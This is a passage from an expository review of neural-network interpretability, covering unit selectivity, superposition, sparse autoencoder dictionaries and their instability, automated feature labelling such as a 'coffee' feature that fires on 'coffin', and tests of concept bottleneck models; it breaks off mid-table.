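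Their experiment with an image generator, similar to the one that Boge discusses, comes closer because they chose the units by concept. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" cut the area of trees in pictures of churches by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The units clearly have the right kind of effect, but almost half of the tree area remained, so the generator doesn't rely on them alone to draw trees.

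Another line of work asks whether networks need selective units at all. A unit's selectivity for a class is

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is its average activation for that class and *b* its average for all others. A unit that averages 6 for airfields and 2 for other scenes has a selectivity of 0.5. Freiesleben describes experiments in which Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it could even improve accuracy, while rewarding it made accuracy worse. Less selective networks also coped better with natural changes to the pictures, though more selective ones were better at resisting some deliberate attacks.

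These experiments show that a network can do well without selective units, but a network that has such units may still rely on them. They also measure selectivity for classes, not concepts. A wheel detector could respond to cars, buses and tractors and so have low selectivity for each class, although "wheel" describes it perfectly.

### Units that respond to several things

Network dissection gives each unit one label, even if the unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things. One unit in Bau and colleagues' examples was active for "white ellipsoids and jets", and another for horses and dogs. Freiesleben reproduces artificial images that were made to activate a third unit strongly, and people see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in them.

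The usual explanation for units that respond to several concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that networks encode more concepts than they have units by letting the concepts overlap. Suppose a layer with two units encodes cats as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and bees as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit responds to cats and bees, and the second to cars and bees. A later layer can still tell the three apart, for example by detecting a bee whenever the two activations sum to more than 1.2. But a picture with both a cat and a car has the activation (1, 1), which also sets off the bee detector, so this encoding works well only if cats and cars rarely appear together.

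Polysemantic units alone don't prove superposition. Rotating a layer with one clean unit per concept would produce polysemantic units, even though the layer has room for every concept. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) notes that some neurons in brains and networks respond cleanly to one thing, while others have mixed responses.

Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata (2026) for the opposing view that many seemingly polysemantic units follow one coherent pattern for which people have no word. For instance, the unit for white ellipsoids and jets might detect pale, elongated shapes. But people can find something in common between any two things, even a plum and a lawnmower. A fair test would be to state the pattern first and then try new cases. If the unit detects pale, elongated shapes, it should also respond to white airships and ignore black jets.

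### Describing more of what a unit does

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each neuron in a language model several descriptions. The method collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations and sorts them by meaning into five clusters. A second language model describes what the excerpts in each cluster have in common. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that earlier work had labelled "possibly monosemantic" received descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

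The researchers checked each description by generating new texts to fit it and measuring how often these activated the neuron more than control texts did. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best of each neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the best of five taken at random from other neurons. The average over all five was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for random ones, so a typical description predicts the neuron's activity only modestly.

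PRISM can't settle the dispute about unnamed patterns. It always makes five clusters, based on similarity as measured by another language model, and classifies a neuron as polysemantic when the clusters' descriptions differ in meaning. A neuron that follows a single unnamed pattern could therefore easily end up with five unrelated descriptions.

How active a neuron is may also matter. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different concepts often produced different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with little overlap. If a neuron's activation is usually around 2 for one concept and around 5 for another, a researcher can change only the values near 5 and leave the first concept mostly unaffected. Interventions like this did much less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron. But a concept that wasn't tested could also produce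 values near 5.

People can also judge a unit without naming anything. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a test in which participants see pictures that activate a unit most and least, then pick which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. They could do this well by recognising a pattern that has no name. The test works equally well for a direction that combines many units, so researchers can use it to compare single units with distributed representations. One large study applied it to nine vision models and found that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret. A later study with an automated measure found that the differences between models came mostly from a minority of very uninterpretable units, which it linked to superposition. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses an automated measure to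 search for interpretable directions, and stresses that such measures need checking against human judgments.

### What a claim about a unit has to show

A researcher who calls unit 150 an airplane detector should report how often it misses airplanes and how often it responds to other things, on new pictures and at both ordinary and extreme activations. The unit should also match airplanes better than random directions do.

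Before saying that the unit represents airplanes for the network, a researcher must also remove it and check how the predictions change. Predictions that depend on airplanes should get worse, others should hardly change, and removing a random unit should do less damage. If removing the unit has no effect, the researcher should remove the other airplane units too before concluding that the network doesn't use them.

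Unit 150 is at most part of how the network represents airplanes, because Bau and colleagues found that more than one unit in its layer matches "airplane". To call it *the* network's airplane concept, a researcher would have to show that no other part of the network has the same function.

The same tests also apply to units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as anything that turns an input into a single number, which includes a direction in activation space. A researcher who replaces unit 150 with a better-matching direction therefore still has to show that the network uses that direction.

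## Dictionary features and concepts

When a unit responds to several unrelated things, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, hoping that each of its dictionary features will respond to only one. A layer with 2,000 units might get a dictionary of 16,000 features, each with its own direction in activation space. The extra features are needed if networks encode more concepts than they have units, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

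### What the training rewards

The autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder turns an activation *z* into one number per dictionary feature:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*z* + *b*ₑ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature is active if its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number:

*ẑ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

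The columns of *W*_d are the directions. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over a large number of activations,

loss = |*z* − *ẑ*|² + λ Σ *f_i*.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises feature activity, so most features are inactive for any given input.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains two details of this formula. The directions normally have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every *f_i* and doubling every direction, without making anything sparser. The penalty adds up the activity instead of counting the active features, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so the count provides no gradient for training. Penalizing the sum also makes feature values too small, an effect called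 shrinkage. If the correct value of a feature is 1, the loss (1 − *f*)² + λ*f* is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the feature gets a value of 0.9.

The loss used to train a dictionary has no term for meaning, people's categories or the network's output, so researchers have to establish after training whether a dictionary feature is related to a concept.

### How "feature" becomes "concept"

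In practice, features are often called concepts before anyone has checked whether they are interpretable or whether the model uses them. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that defines concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model". The library collects activations, learns a "concept space" from them, labels each dimension, and estimates how much each one matters to the output. Each dimension counts as a learned concept as soon as the space exists, before either check. Users can also choose single neurons as the dimensions, so "concept" means whatever the chosen method returns, much as it did when Fel and colleagues called each column of a matrix a concept.

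The survey by Barez and colleagues is similarly inconsistent. It defines a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how that concept is expressed. But it also uses the common term "dead feature" for a dictionary item that almost never activates, and reports that these can make up 10–50% of a badly tuned dictionary. An item that never activates predicts nothing, so it isn't a feature by the survey's own definition. This is harmless for dead items, but calling a live item a feature can imply that it has a concept when nobody has tested for one.

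Joshi and colleagues list four things that researchers call features: neurons, linear directions, dictionary items, and the components of a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour). They use the word for any subspace, meaningful or not. They contrast all of these with causal representation learning, in which researchers assume that the data came from real underlying factors and study when a method can recover them. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reserve "feature" for a concept the model operates on and call the learned direction a "latent".

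| What "feature" refers to | Who describes this use | Vehicle or content |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron, a direction, a dictionary item or a circuit component | Joshi and colleagues, as four common uses | Vehicle |
| Any subspace of activation space | Joshi and colleagues, as their own use | Vehicle |
| A structure that predicts and affects a concept | Barez and colleagues | Vehicle, picked out by its content |
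| A concept the model operates on | Bolik and colleagues | Content |

Some disagreements about features disappear once people say whether "feature" means the content represented or the vehicle, which is the direction that represents it. Suppose two dictionaries for the same layer each contain an item that is active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but the two items point in different directions. One researcher says that both dictionaries found the same feature, and another says that they found different ones. They agree on the facts, since the items have the same content but different vehicles. They could still disagree about other facts, such as whether either item is also active for other bridges or whether changing it affects what the model writes.

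### Dictionaries of different sizes

Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a list of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B.

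One way to test whether a small dictionary is complete is to insert features from a larger dictionary into it. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted feature adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For GPT-2, features whose cosine similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, so the small dictionaries were incomplete.

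Many other features in the larger dictionaries repeated features from the smaller ones, but some resembled several of those features at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a larger dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, a blue square activates both features at a value of 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. A single "blue square" feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary therefore achieves a lower loss with features that add no new information.

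To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

These results are strong evidence against a canonical list, but they don't show that "Einstein" or "blue square" isn't a concept. People have the concept of a blue square as well as those of blue and square, and on the classical view every complex concept has parts. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which affects which concepts are on the list, so nobody can tell from a dictionary how many concepts a network has or which ones are basic.

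In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for the word "bank", for example, might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Williams and colleagues argue that this is a problem only if one assumes that a network has a single correct decomposition. Biologists study organs and cells without asking which is the right level, and a researcher can likewise choose the dictionary that suits her purpose.

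### Features with gaps

That defence doesn't cover absorption, where a feature misses inputs that it should respond to. Barez and colleagues report an example from David Chanin and colleagues in which a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive for "short" because a feature for that particular word is active instead. If the activation for "short" is the sum of an S-word direction and a direction for the word itself, a "short" feature that points halfway between them can rebuild it alone. This takes one active feature instead of two, the same saving as with the blue square.

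Someone who inspects the S feature will see it respond to many words that start with S and may not notice the exceptions. They may then wrongly infer that every word it doesn't respond to starts with another letter. To find the exceptions, Chanin and colleagues compare the feature with a linear probe for the same concept. Absorption is likely where the probe responds strongly, the feature doesn't, and another active feature points in a similar direction to the probe.

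### Dictionaries from different random seeds

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose kept the model and data the same and changed only the random seed, which sets those weights. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred with a different seed. According to Barez and colleagues, frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot.

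The researcher's purposes don't help here, because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. But a feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily spurious. If the network has more concepts than the dictionary can hold, two runs could find different samples of them. The result does mean that a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

### Random networks and simple baselines

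Dictionary features often look convincing because people can describe them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) tested how much this shows. They trained autoencoders on language models that had random weights and no training. They then had a language model describe each feature from examples, and automatically scored each description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. Features from the random models scored about as well as features from trained ones.

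Even a random network has different activations for different words, so a feature that is active for "Tuesday" can be real and easy to describe in such a network. The score therefore shows that a description fits the inputs that activate a feature, but not that the network learned the concept or uses it. A high score for a trained network means little unless the same method scores lower on a random one.

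*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested how well dictionary features in two sizes of Gemma 2 could detect a concept in text or steer the model towards it. Each concept came from the label of the feature being tested. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. A much simpler method was better at detection: subtracting the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. The best way to steer the model was to ask for the concept in the prompt.

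The simple detector had an advantage because, unlike the dictionary, it learned from labelled examples of the concept. Some features may also have failed because their labels were wrong. Either way, a feature that is a poor detector of the concept it is labelled with does not represent that concept.

### Yellow shovels

Even if each feature has a clear meaning, an explanation usually lists several, and readers will assume that their meanings can be added together. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add features without removing any. Bolik and colleagues tested this by putting 200 nouns, with up to five adjectives each, into the sentence "This is a …" and recording which features were active at the noun. If five features are active for "shovel" and only three of those remain active for "yellow shovel", the loss is 40%.

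The losses were typically between 20% and 60% and grew as more adjectives were added. The main results come from a small model, Gemma 3 270M, but models with up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are dictionaries designed to reduce absorption (where, for example, a "yellow shovel" feature replaces a general "shovel" feature), lost features in much the same way, so absorption may not explain the losses. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the network may already have used them.

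The count gives barely active and strongly active features equal weight, so it may exaggerate how much meaning is lost. It is unclear whether the instability comes from the autoencoder or from the network, whose own activation for "shovel" changes when "yellow" comes before it. Either way, a list of active features can't be read as a list of properties the model attributes to the shovel.

Bolik and colleagues also repeated the tests of Shani and colleagues, measuring the similarity of two words by how many active features they shared. The features matched human categories no better than the original activations did. Their correlation with human ratings of typicality was near zero for most categories.

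### What dictionary features are good for

The most direct evidence in favour of dictionary features compares them with neurons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) took the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech and measured how many all four shared. The overlap was about 38% for the model's own neurons and about 18% for a dictionary of 16,000 features. On all five datasets, the larger of two dictionaries had less overlap than the smaller.

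They also scored, from 0 to 1, how well the activations of a neuron or feature separate different concepts. For topics of news stories, the average was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for features in the dictionary of 16,000 and 0.71 for those in the dictionary of 65,000. This comparison favors the dictionaries because any neuron or feature that is active for only one concept scores 1, which can easily happen when a feature is rarely active.

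Their experiments on removing concepts avoid this problem. They measured how much an intervention lowered accuracy on the target concept compared with other concepts. When they switched the relevant features off, dictionary features did better than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, dictionary features did better in 38 of 40. So the features separate concepts better than neurons do, but they still overlap enough that switching one off affects other concepts.

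Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) offer a different defense of sparse autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They argue that the bad results come from tasks where the researcher already has a concept in mind, and the good ones from tasks where she doesn't. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend probes or other supervised methods for known concepts. Suppose a researcher browses the features of a model that ranks job applications and finds one that is active for gaps in employment. She can then collect examples of such gaps, train a probe, and edit some applications to see whether the ranking changes. The feature has been useful even if it misses half the gaps and wouldn't appear in an autoencoder trained with another seed.

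This seems the best way to reconcile the results, and it explains why the features can be valuable despite *AxBench*. But it only supports using them as a source of hypotheses about a network's concepts, which they could be without being the concepts themselves.

### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Others want to fix the instability. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose that researchers routinely report how well dictionaries from different seeds agree. Their measure pairs each feature *a_i* in one dictionary with a feature *b_j* in the other, choosing the pairs so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

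score = (1/*n*) max Σ |*a_i · b_j*| / (|*a_i*| |*b_j*|).

If one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the best pairing gives similarities of 1 and 0.8 and a score of 0.9.

One test used artificial data made from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. Top-K autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active, recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. In so few dimensions, two random sets of 16 directions would score about 0.6, so the standard design did hardly better than chance. On activations from a language model, where the chance score is much lower, Top-K dictionaries from different seeds reached about 0.80.

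Song and colleagues support this with a theorem. If every activation is an exact combination of *k* features from a dictionary of *d*, and different combinations never give the same activation, then a suitable set of *k* · C(*d*, *k*)² examples determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. Here C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features. With 16 features and three active, that is 940,800 examples. With 16,384 features and 32 active, it is about 10²⁰⁰, far more than anyone could collect. The artificial test worked with 50,000 examples, so fewer can be enough, but the theorem can't guarantee anything about a real language model. The test also gave the autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct *k*, which nobody knows for a real network.

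Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking in language models, where Top-K dictionaries depended more on the seed than standard ones. They counted the features that recurred, but the score averages similarities, so the results are hard to compare. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a fairly close partner, or that most have an exact partner and the rest have none.

If dictionaries from different training runs learned the same features, research would be easier to repeat, because researchers could reuse the labels from one dictionary in the next. This agreement wouldn't show that the features are right, because if the loss favours "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", every run may learn "blue square".

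Among newer designs, gated autoencoders determine whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, which reduces shrinkage, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction doesn't reliably improve results on practical tasks. Cross-layer transcoders rebuild the outputs of several layers from features found in earlier ones, so they describe part of the network's computation as well as its activations. However, when researchers replaced the original outputs with the rebuilt ones in an 18-layer model, its top prediction stayed the same for only about half of the prompts.

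Another approach retrains the language model together with the autoencoder and keeps the features' directions perpendicular, which makes the features much easier to recover. The resulting features may well be the retrained network's own, but the aim was to explain the original network.

### When a dictionary feature is a concept

In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, any set of inputs counts as a concept. By that definition, every dictionary feature that is ever active corresponds to a concept, the set of inputs that activate it, so there is nothing to test. Most people who call a feature a concept mean something stronger, such as that the network represents "starts with S" and uses it.

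To justify saying that a feature represents a concept, a researcher can start with the same tests that would show whether a unit represents airplanes. Because absorption can make the feature miss some examples of the concept, she should also compare it with a linear probe to find them. She can't say that the network learned the concept unless the feature matches it better than the best feature from a network with random weights.

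Researchers can remove the feature, but Barez and colleagues also suggest switching it on, which should produce the concept in the model's behaviour and change little else.

None of this requires the feature to recur with another seed or in a larger dictionary. Recurrence and tests like the one with the yellow shovel matter for claims about a whole dictionary, such as the claim that it lists the concepts a network has.

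The S feature would fail at the start because it doesn't activate on "short". But the S feature and the features that absorb parts of it might together cover all S-words. If switching off the whole group made the model worse at questions about first letters and at little else, the group would represent "starts with S", although no single feature in it does.

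## Words and concepts

A feature for "starts with S" tracks spelling, whereas a feature for coffee should track a drink. The difference is easy to miss because people use one name for three things: the six-letter string "coffee"; the concept of coffee, which someone can have without knowing those letters; and sometimes a unit, direction or dictionary feature labelled "coffee". Whoever applies the label is claiming that this part of the network represents the concept, but the part may respond only to the string, or to something else that often comes with it.

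Words and concepts don't correspond one to one. "Exposure" can mean contact with a hazard or the amount of light that reaches a camera's sensor. "Coffin" and "casket" are different words for roughly the same thing. The French word "café" means both coffee and the place that serves it, for which English usually has two words. If every test sentence uses the same word in the same sense, a feature that tracks the word and a feature that tracks the meaning will give identical results.

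### How a feature gets its label

A network can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The common procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the network and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a second language model the excerpts with the strongest activity and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a language model only this description and have it predict the feature's activity on other excerpts.
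4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Labeling a feature from the excerpts that activate it most strongly can make the label too narrow. Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff", and the collection mentions coffee far more often than coffins. The strongest excerpts may then all be about coffee, with nothing to suggest that the feature also responds to "coffin".

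A label can also be too broad and still score well. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example of a neuron that is active only for "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". The score they examined used ten excerpts, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%. The label will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though half of what it covers is wrong.

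Polysemantic neurons cause a similar problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuronScope* that forcing a single description on such a neuron produces a vague generalisation.

Contrasting examples help prevent labels that are too broad. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, show the labelling model ten images that activate a feature and ten that don't, including five chosen because they resemble the first ten. They call the resulting name "only a hypothesis", so they have a language model check for the named concept in up to 1,000 images and train a new detector on its answers. The new detector should fit the name better than the feature did, but it may differ more from what the original network computes.

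Methods that choose the closest name from a fixed vocabulary have the "bad lot" problem that Räz raised about network dissection. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes two features of an image model that both received the name "tree". When the researchers added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the vocabulary, each feature got a more accurate name. When they removed "tree" instead, the names became "ornaments" and "branches".

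### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested whether features behave as their automatic labels suggest. They used the language model Llama 3.1 8B and public sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. They checked where a feature was active, then steered the model by amplifying or suppressing that feature while the model wrote.

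One feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much as its label suggests. It was active on words like "espresso", and its activity rose across four groups of sentences, each more closely related to coffee than the last. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". It did not respond to the coffee terms in a passage about a barista, because the model treats "coffee" as a single token. The label was therefore too narrow, since it left out coffins, and too broad, since it covered most ordinary mentions of coffee, which did not activate the feature.

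To test steering, Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they strongly suppressed the feature. The word changed while the meaning stayed almost the same, as one would expect if the feature affects a string. However, this is a single continuation, and some other disturbance might also have made the model switch to "casket". Comparing the result with equally strong random changes would show whether this feature was responsible.

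Amplifying the same feature made the model write about coffee. This is consistent with the label, but also with a push towards "coff", which would naturally produce "coffee" because the prompt was again "My favorite drink is". A better test would be to amplify the feature in the funeral sentence and see whether the model writes about coffins or coffee.

Ronge and colleagues used different prompts to test a feature labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", which was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Amplifying the feature changed the model's answer to a question about a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. After "My day starts", amplifying it made the model write "in the morning" and "morning routine", without mentioning Morocco. A feature that promotes the letters "mor" would explain both results.

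Steering features with the same label can also have very different effects. Ronge and colleagues took three features from different layers, all labeled "references to coffee", and amplified each by the same amounts after the prompt "My favorite drink is".

| Layer of the feature | Amplified by 5 | Amplified by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Broken text that repeats "coffee" | Broken text made of coffee words |
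| 19 | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 29 | Margaritas and mojitos, as without steering | Fluent text about coffee |

Other features matched neither the word nor the meaning in their label. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive for "coffee" on its own but active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "drank poison". Another, labelled as about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens.

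Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how common such mismatches are. They also found features that fitted their labels well, including one for regret and sadness and one for making lists. They argue that even a few easily found failures are worrying if people want to use features to keep models safe. These failures are a good reason to check each label before relying on it, but they aren't evidence that most labels are wrong. The coffin case also doesn't show that the feature itself is defective, because the results would mostly fit the label "the token 'coff'".

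### Counting both kinds of mistake

A fair test of a label has to check for both things the label wrongly includes and things it misses. Huang and colleagues applied such a test to labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose labels had the highest scores.

For each label, they had another model produce words and phrases that fit it, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those fitted the label. This gives two measures:

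- Precision is the share of strings fitting the label that activate the neuron. It averaged 0.64.
- Recall is the share of strings activating the neuron that fit the label. It averaged 0.50.

Even among the best-scored labels, about a third of what they covered did not activate the neuron, and they missed half of what did. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. These labels were still much better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a combined measure, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero.

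Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the model relied on these neurons for the concepts in their labels. For example, they swapped a neuron's activation between prompts like "The year after 2023 is" with different years. They found no evidence that the model relied on individual neurons for these concepts. The information may be spread across many neurons. A probe using 16 neurons with similar labels scored 0.73 on the combined measure, while one using 16 random neurons scored 0.69.

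Many evaluations test for only one kind of mistake. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists several earlier studies as measuring only recall or something close to it, often by asking people whether a label fitted the inputs that activated a unit. A label as broad as "text" would have perfect recall for every neuron in a language model.

More recent methods are designed to produce better labels. Liu and colleagues' method splits a description into separate conditions, groups the conditions by meaning, and has a language model revise a description for each group several times, using the scores of earlier attempts. In tests on three newer language models, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was about 0.05 to 0.10 higher with these revisions than without them, reaching between 0.39 and 0.66. Because the score is a correlation, a label could score higher and still include rare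 cases that don't activate the neuron, like "2001".

### Random words in image classifiers

Words can also seem to explain a classifier's answers when their meaning contributes little. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, turns both into vectors so that a picture's vector lies close to those of phrases that describe it. It can classify a picture by finding the closest phrase of the form "A photo of a waffle". Researchers improved its accuracy by having GPT-3 write descriptions of each class, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, and averaging the picture's similarity to each class's descriptions. The descriptions also looked like reasons for the answer.

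Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced these descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random characters.

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy on eight collections of pictures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |
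| A broader category, such as "food" (on five of the eight) | 58.96% |

Random text worked as well as the real descriptions, so most of the improvement probably came from averaging over many versions of the phrase. The meaning of the descriptions still affected CLIP, since descriptions of the wrong class made it less accurate than no descriptions at all. The descriptions and the random text also changed its answers for different pictures, and combining both with the broader categories gave the highest average, 60.21%. Because of the random-text result, the gain in accuracy can't be used as evidence that CLIP recognised waffles by their round shape.

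The broader categories help partly because class names are ambiguous. A "boxer" can be a dog or an athlete, and the phrase "a photo of a breed: a boxer" specifies the dog. GPT-3, for example, listed "webbed feet" as a feature of Peking duck, which was a dish in that collection.

### Bottlenecks with meaningless names

Random names can work in concept bottleneck models too. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built models whose "concepts" were either random strings, such as "hboxpfschan", or terms from Roman law. Both kinds of model classified photographs of 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy.

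In many recent bottleneck models, each concept score is a weighted sum of the image's activations, and each class score is a weighted sum of the concept scores, so each class score is also a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose an image has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the correct class depends only on *a*₁. If two random strings are used as concepts and their scores are *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *a*₁ − *a*₂, adding half of each score gives *a*₁. With different strings, training would find different weights, but the model would make the same predictions.

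This works only if there are enough different scores to recover the information the classifier needs. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the concepts with random weighted sums. Accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck as the number of sums grew. Bottlenecks with learned concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

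Tapli and colleagues recommend setting negative values to zero inside the part of the model that computes the concept scores, so that the two stages no longer have to reduce to a single weighted sum. The scores can still leak information beyond the concepts they are named after, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with their detectors for the digits 4 and 5.

High accuracy shows that the scores together contain enough information to predict the class, but it is almost no evidence for or against their names being right. A score named "curved beak" might agree perfectly with an ornithologist's judgment even if random strings would have identified the birds equally well. Checking the name requires comparing the score with labelled pictures of curved and straight beaks.

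### Translation as a test

Translation changes the words but keeps most of the meaning, so it can help show whether a feature tracks words or meaning. The coffee feature in layer 18 was also active on coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the same passage. The German result is weaker evidence that the feature tracks meaning, because that text contains "Espresso", "Arabica" and "Cappuccino", which look almost the same in English. The Japanese text uses a different script, so the feature can't have been responding to English spelling there.

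In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) used translation to filter features. They started with formal descriptions of categories such as "author" from several databases about conferences, where experts had marked which categories correspond. They turned each description into English text, translated it automatically, and recorded which dictionary features were active in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They kept only the features active for both the English text and its translation, and averaged their activations.

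If these features capture meaning, corresponding categories should have similar features. O'Reilly and colleagues measured how strongly the similarity between two categories' features correlated with whether the experts had matched the categories.

| Features used | Short descriptions | Longer descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Shared by English and French | 0.39 | 0.20 |
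| Shared by English and Chinese | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The shared features did better in every case, though only barely for French with the longer descriptions. The study used only 174 matched pairs, and the automatic translations were often garbled. Keeping only features that are active twice might also remove noise unrelated to language. Repeating the procedure with two English paraphrases would show how much of the improvement depends on translation.

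For one description of "author", three shared features survived translation, and their automatic labels concerned the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". Either the labels are wrong or these features don't represent anything about authors, and the correlations can't show which. A feature that is active on nearly all text would also survive translation, so activity in two languages is evidence of a shared meaning only if the feature is inactive on unrelated text.

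Ambiguous words allow a sharper test of whether a feature tracks a concept or a word. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" that was also active on "exposure" in a sentence about photography. German uses "Belichtung" for the photographic sense and other words, such as "Exposition", for contact with a hazard. If the feature tracks hazards, it should be active on "Exposition" in a text about chemicals and inactive on "Belichtung". If it is inactive on both, it probably tracks the English word.

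## Human-defined and model-native concepts

A human-defined concept, such as "striped", is one that people specify before they examine a network. A model-native concept is a category that the network uses, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept can be both if the network's category matches the one people specified. An ontology mismatch occurs when the two sets of categories don't match. For example, a feature labelled "exposure" might respond to a regular pattern other than the English word or any of its meanings. The label would then be wrong, and there might be no better word for the pattern.

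### Four ways the categories can line up

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge that people and a machine share, knowledge that only people have and knowledge that only the machine has. Concepts can also overlap in part. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suspect that partial overlap is the usual case, and expect most concepts that look shared to differ on close inspection.

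| Who has the concept | Example in an animal classifier | What an explanation can report |
|---|---|---|
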